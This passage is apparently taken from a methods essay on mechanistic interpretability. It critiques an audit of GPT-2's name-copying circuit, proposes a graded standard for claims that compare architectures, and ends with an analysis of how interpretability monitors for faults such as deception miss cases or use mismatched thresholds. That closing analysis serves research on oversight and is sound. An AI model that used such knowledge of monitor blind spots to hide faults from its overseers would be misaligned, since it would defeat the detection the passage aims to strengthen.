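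The audit also lists task specificity as untested, but Merullo and colleagues provide relevant evidence. They gave GPT-2 Medium descriptions of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. The circuits for names and colours shared 25 of the 32 heads that appeared in either. The model has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share about two. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the name circuit, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Much of the circuit therefore seems to select one of several candidates for copying, whether or not they are names, so "indirect object identification" is too narrow a label for that part. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) keeps the task and varies the prompts instead, adding some that repeat the other name as well, which the original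 format never did.

Some of the audit's numbers are also unreliable. It uses 87% both for what the circuit achieves alone and for what the model loses without it. These can be very different. If two separate circuits could each do the whole job, either one alone would achieve 100%, and the model would lose nothing without it. The audit also reports that removing head 10.7 lowers the model's preference for the right name, though by less than removing head 9.9 does. Wang and colleagues found that disrupting 10.7 raises this preference, because the head normally reduces it. Lin and Liu wrongly describe Wang and colleagues' paper as patching 10 heads. A source and a date for every entry would make such errors easier to find.

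### A graded standard

The standard below combines these proposals with the psychometric levels of invariance. No journal or organisation has adopted it. Each row includes all the requirements of the rows above it and allows the claim that the previous row rules out.

| What the study has shown | Minimum record | Permitted sentence | Forbidden sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The procedure runs | Model versions, location of the activations, settings, a check that the intervention works, reliability, a baseline, and all failed or excluded models | "Patching layer 12 of the image model restored 40% of the lost score." | "In both models, the score reflects what a layer contributes to naming the country." |
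| The structure matches | Definition of the construct, corresponding parts chosen beforehand, causal assumptions for each model, and agreement between independent methods in each model | "In both models, the score reflects what a layer contributes to naming the country." | "Going from layer 8 to layer 12 raises the contribution more in the text model." |
| The slopes match | Anchors at several true values, both slopes, the interval for their difference, and a margin set beforehand | "Going from layer 8 to layer 12 raises the contribution more in the text model." | "Layer 12 contributes more in the text model than in the image model." |
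| The zero points match too | The gap between the groups at both ends of the range, with intervals, and results for each item | "Layer 12 contributes more in the text model than in the image model." | "Text transformers rely more on their middle layers than image networks do." |

"Match" means the whole interval for the difference lies within the margin. The margin also limits the permitted sentence in the last row. With a margin of 0.10, the method may give equal contributions scores that differ by up to 0.10, so a difference of 0.08 between two models could come entirely from the method.

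The last forbidden sentence is about text transformers and image networks in general, so supporting it would require testing models from many independent families.

If the slopes or zero points differ, researchers can still make the last permitted claim by converting scores to true values. They then have to report the conversion equations, include the equations' errors in the final interval, and state that they assume natural models follow the same lines as the anchors.

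Few existing comparisons support claims beyond the second row. For GPT-2 Small and Medium, attention patterns and patching are both evidence that most of the heads have similar roles, so researchers can write that both models detect the repeated name and steer the copying heads away from it, but not that the circuit contributes more in one model than in the other. The claim that 99.98% of Mamba's SAE features align with Pythia's belongs in the first row because the study has no null value for the match.

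A worked example in Mechanistic Validity's *B — How to Write a Verdict Statement* ends with the exact model, data and number of seeds, followed by a list of what the researchers didn't test. A comparison of two architectures could end the same way: "We tested one text model and one image model on 200 landmarks with three seeds. We did not test zero points, other model families, or photographs from other collections." This adds one or two lines and prevents readers from mistaking an untested property for a confirmed one.

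### When a working tool is enough

Even someone who only wants a tool that works may need all this. Lan and colleagues consider the view that a steering method which steers well needs no further justification, and reply that somebody still has to define "well" and check that the benchmark resembles real use. Barez and colleagues ask a similar question, whether anyone would still need to understand a model's mechanisms if its safety could be guaranteed in another way, and report that the field hasn't agreed on an answer.

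An interpretability tool can be useful in one model even if its score means something different in another. An engineer can define success for an image model alone and test the tool there, without considering what its score meant in text. For example, SAE features reduced Whisper's false detections of speech even though few of Whisper's features matched HuBERT's.

The objection therefore succeeds when the goal is to detect or fix a fault and the engineer tests the tool on the new model, using enough real faults that played no part in building it. If a detector catches 20 out of 20 faults, it could still miss up to about 14% of faults, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses no more than 5% requires catching 59 out of 59. The engineer also has to repeat the test when the inputs change. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector or a monitor based on SAE features can stop working without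 producing an error.

Sharing one alarm threshold between models is different. Suppose a monitor's score for risk follows the two lines from the anchor example:

text score = 0.05 + 0.92 × risk,
image score = 0.20 + 0.40 × risk.

An alarm set at a score of 0.5 goes off for text when the risk exceeds 0.49, but for images only when the risk exceeds 0.75. An image with a risk of 0.7 scores 0.48 and does not trigger it. A separate threshold of about 0.40 for images would fix this, and the engineer could find it using only labelled images. A common threshold would work only if the slopes and zero points matched. Even then, the rates of missed risks and false alarms could differ if the scores are noisier in one modality.

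Ranking models by their scores also requires a common scale. If a text model with an average risk of 0.5 scored 0.51 and an image model with an average risk of 0.7 scored 0.48, a buyer comparing the scores would choose the riskier model. Validating the monitor separately on each model doesn't prevent this, because each version could catch 95% of faults at its own threshold even if the two sets of scores weren't comparable.

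The most dangerous use of a monitor is to treat a low score as evidence that a model has no fault, because a missed fault raises no alarm. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden fault and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If it catches 95% of faults, a model that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being faulty. If it catches only 30% after the move to images, passing only lowers that chance from 10% to about 7%, yet the test result looks the same.

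Testing the method on labelled faults in the new model would reveal the lower detection rate. For a behaviour such as deception, though, researchers may have no confirmed natural cases to test. They can plant some, but the results depend heavily on how they do it. Barez and colleagues recommend limiting negative claims to the part of the model that was searched, for example the components with the top 10% of importance scores. A report on a new architecture should also give the detection rate for that architecture: "We found no deception circuit among these components. In this model, the same search found 12 of 40 planted circuits."
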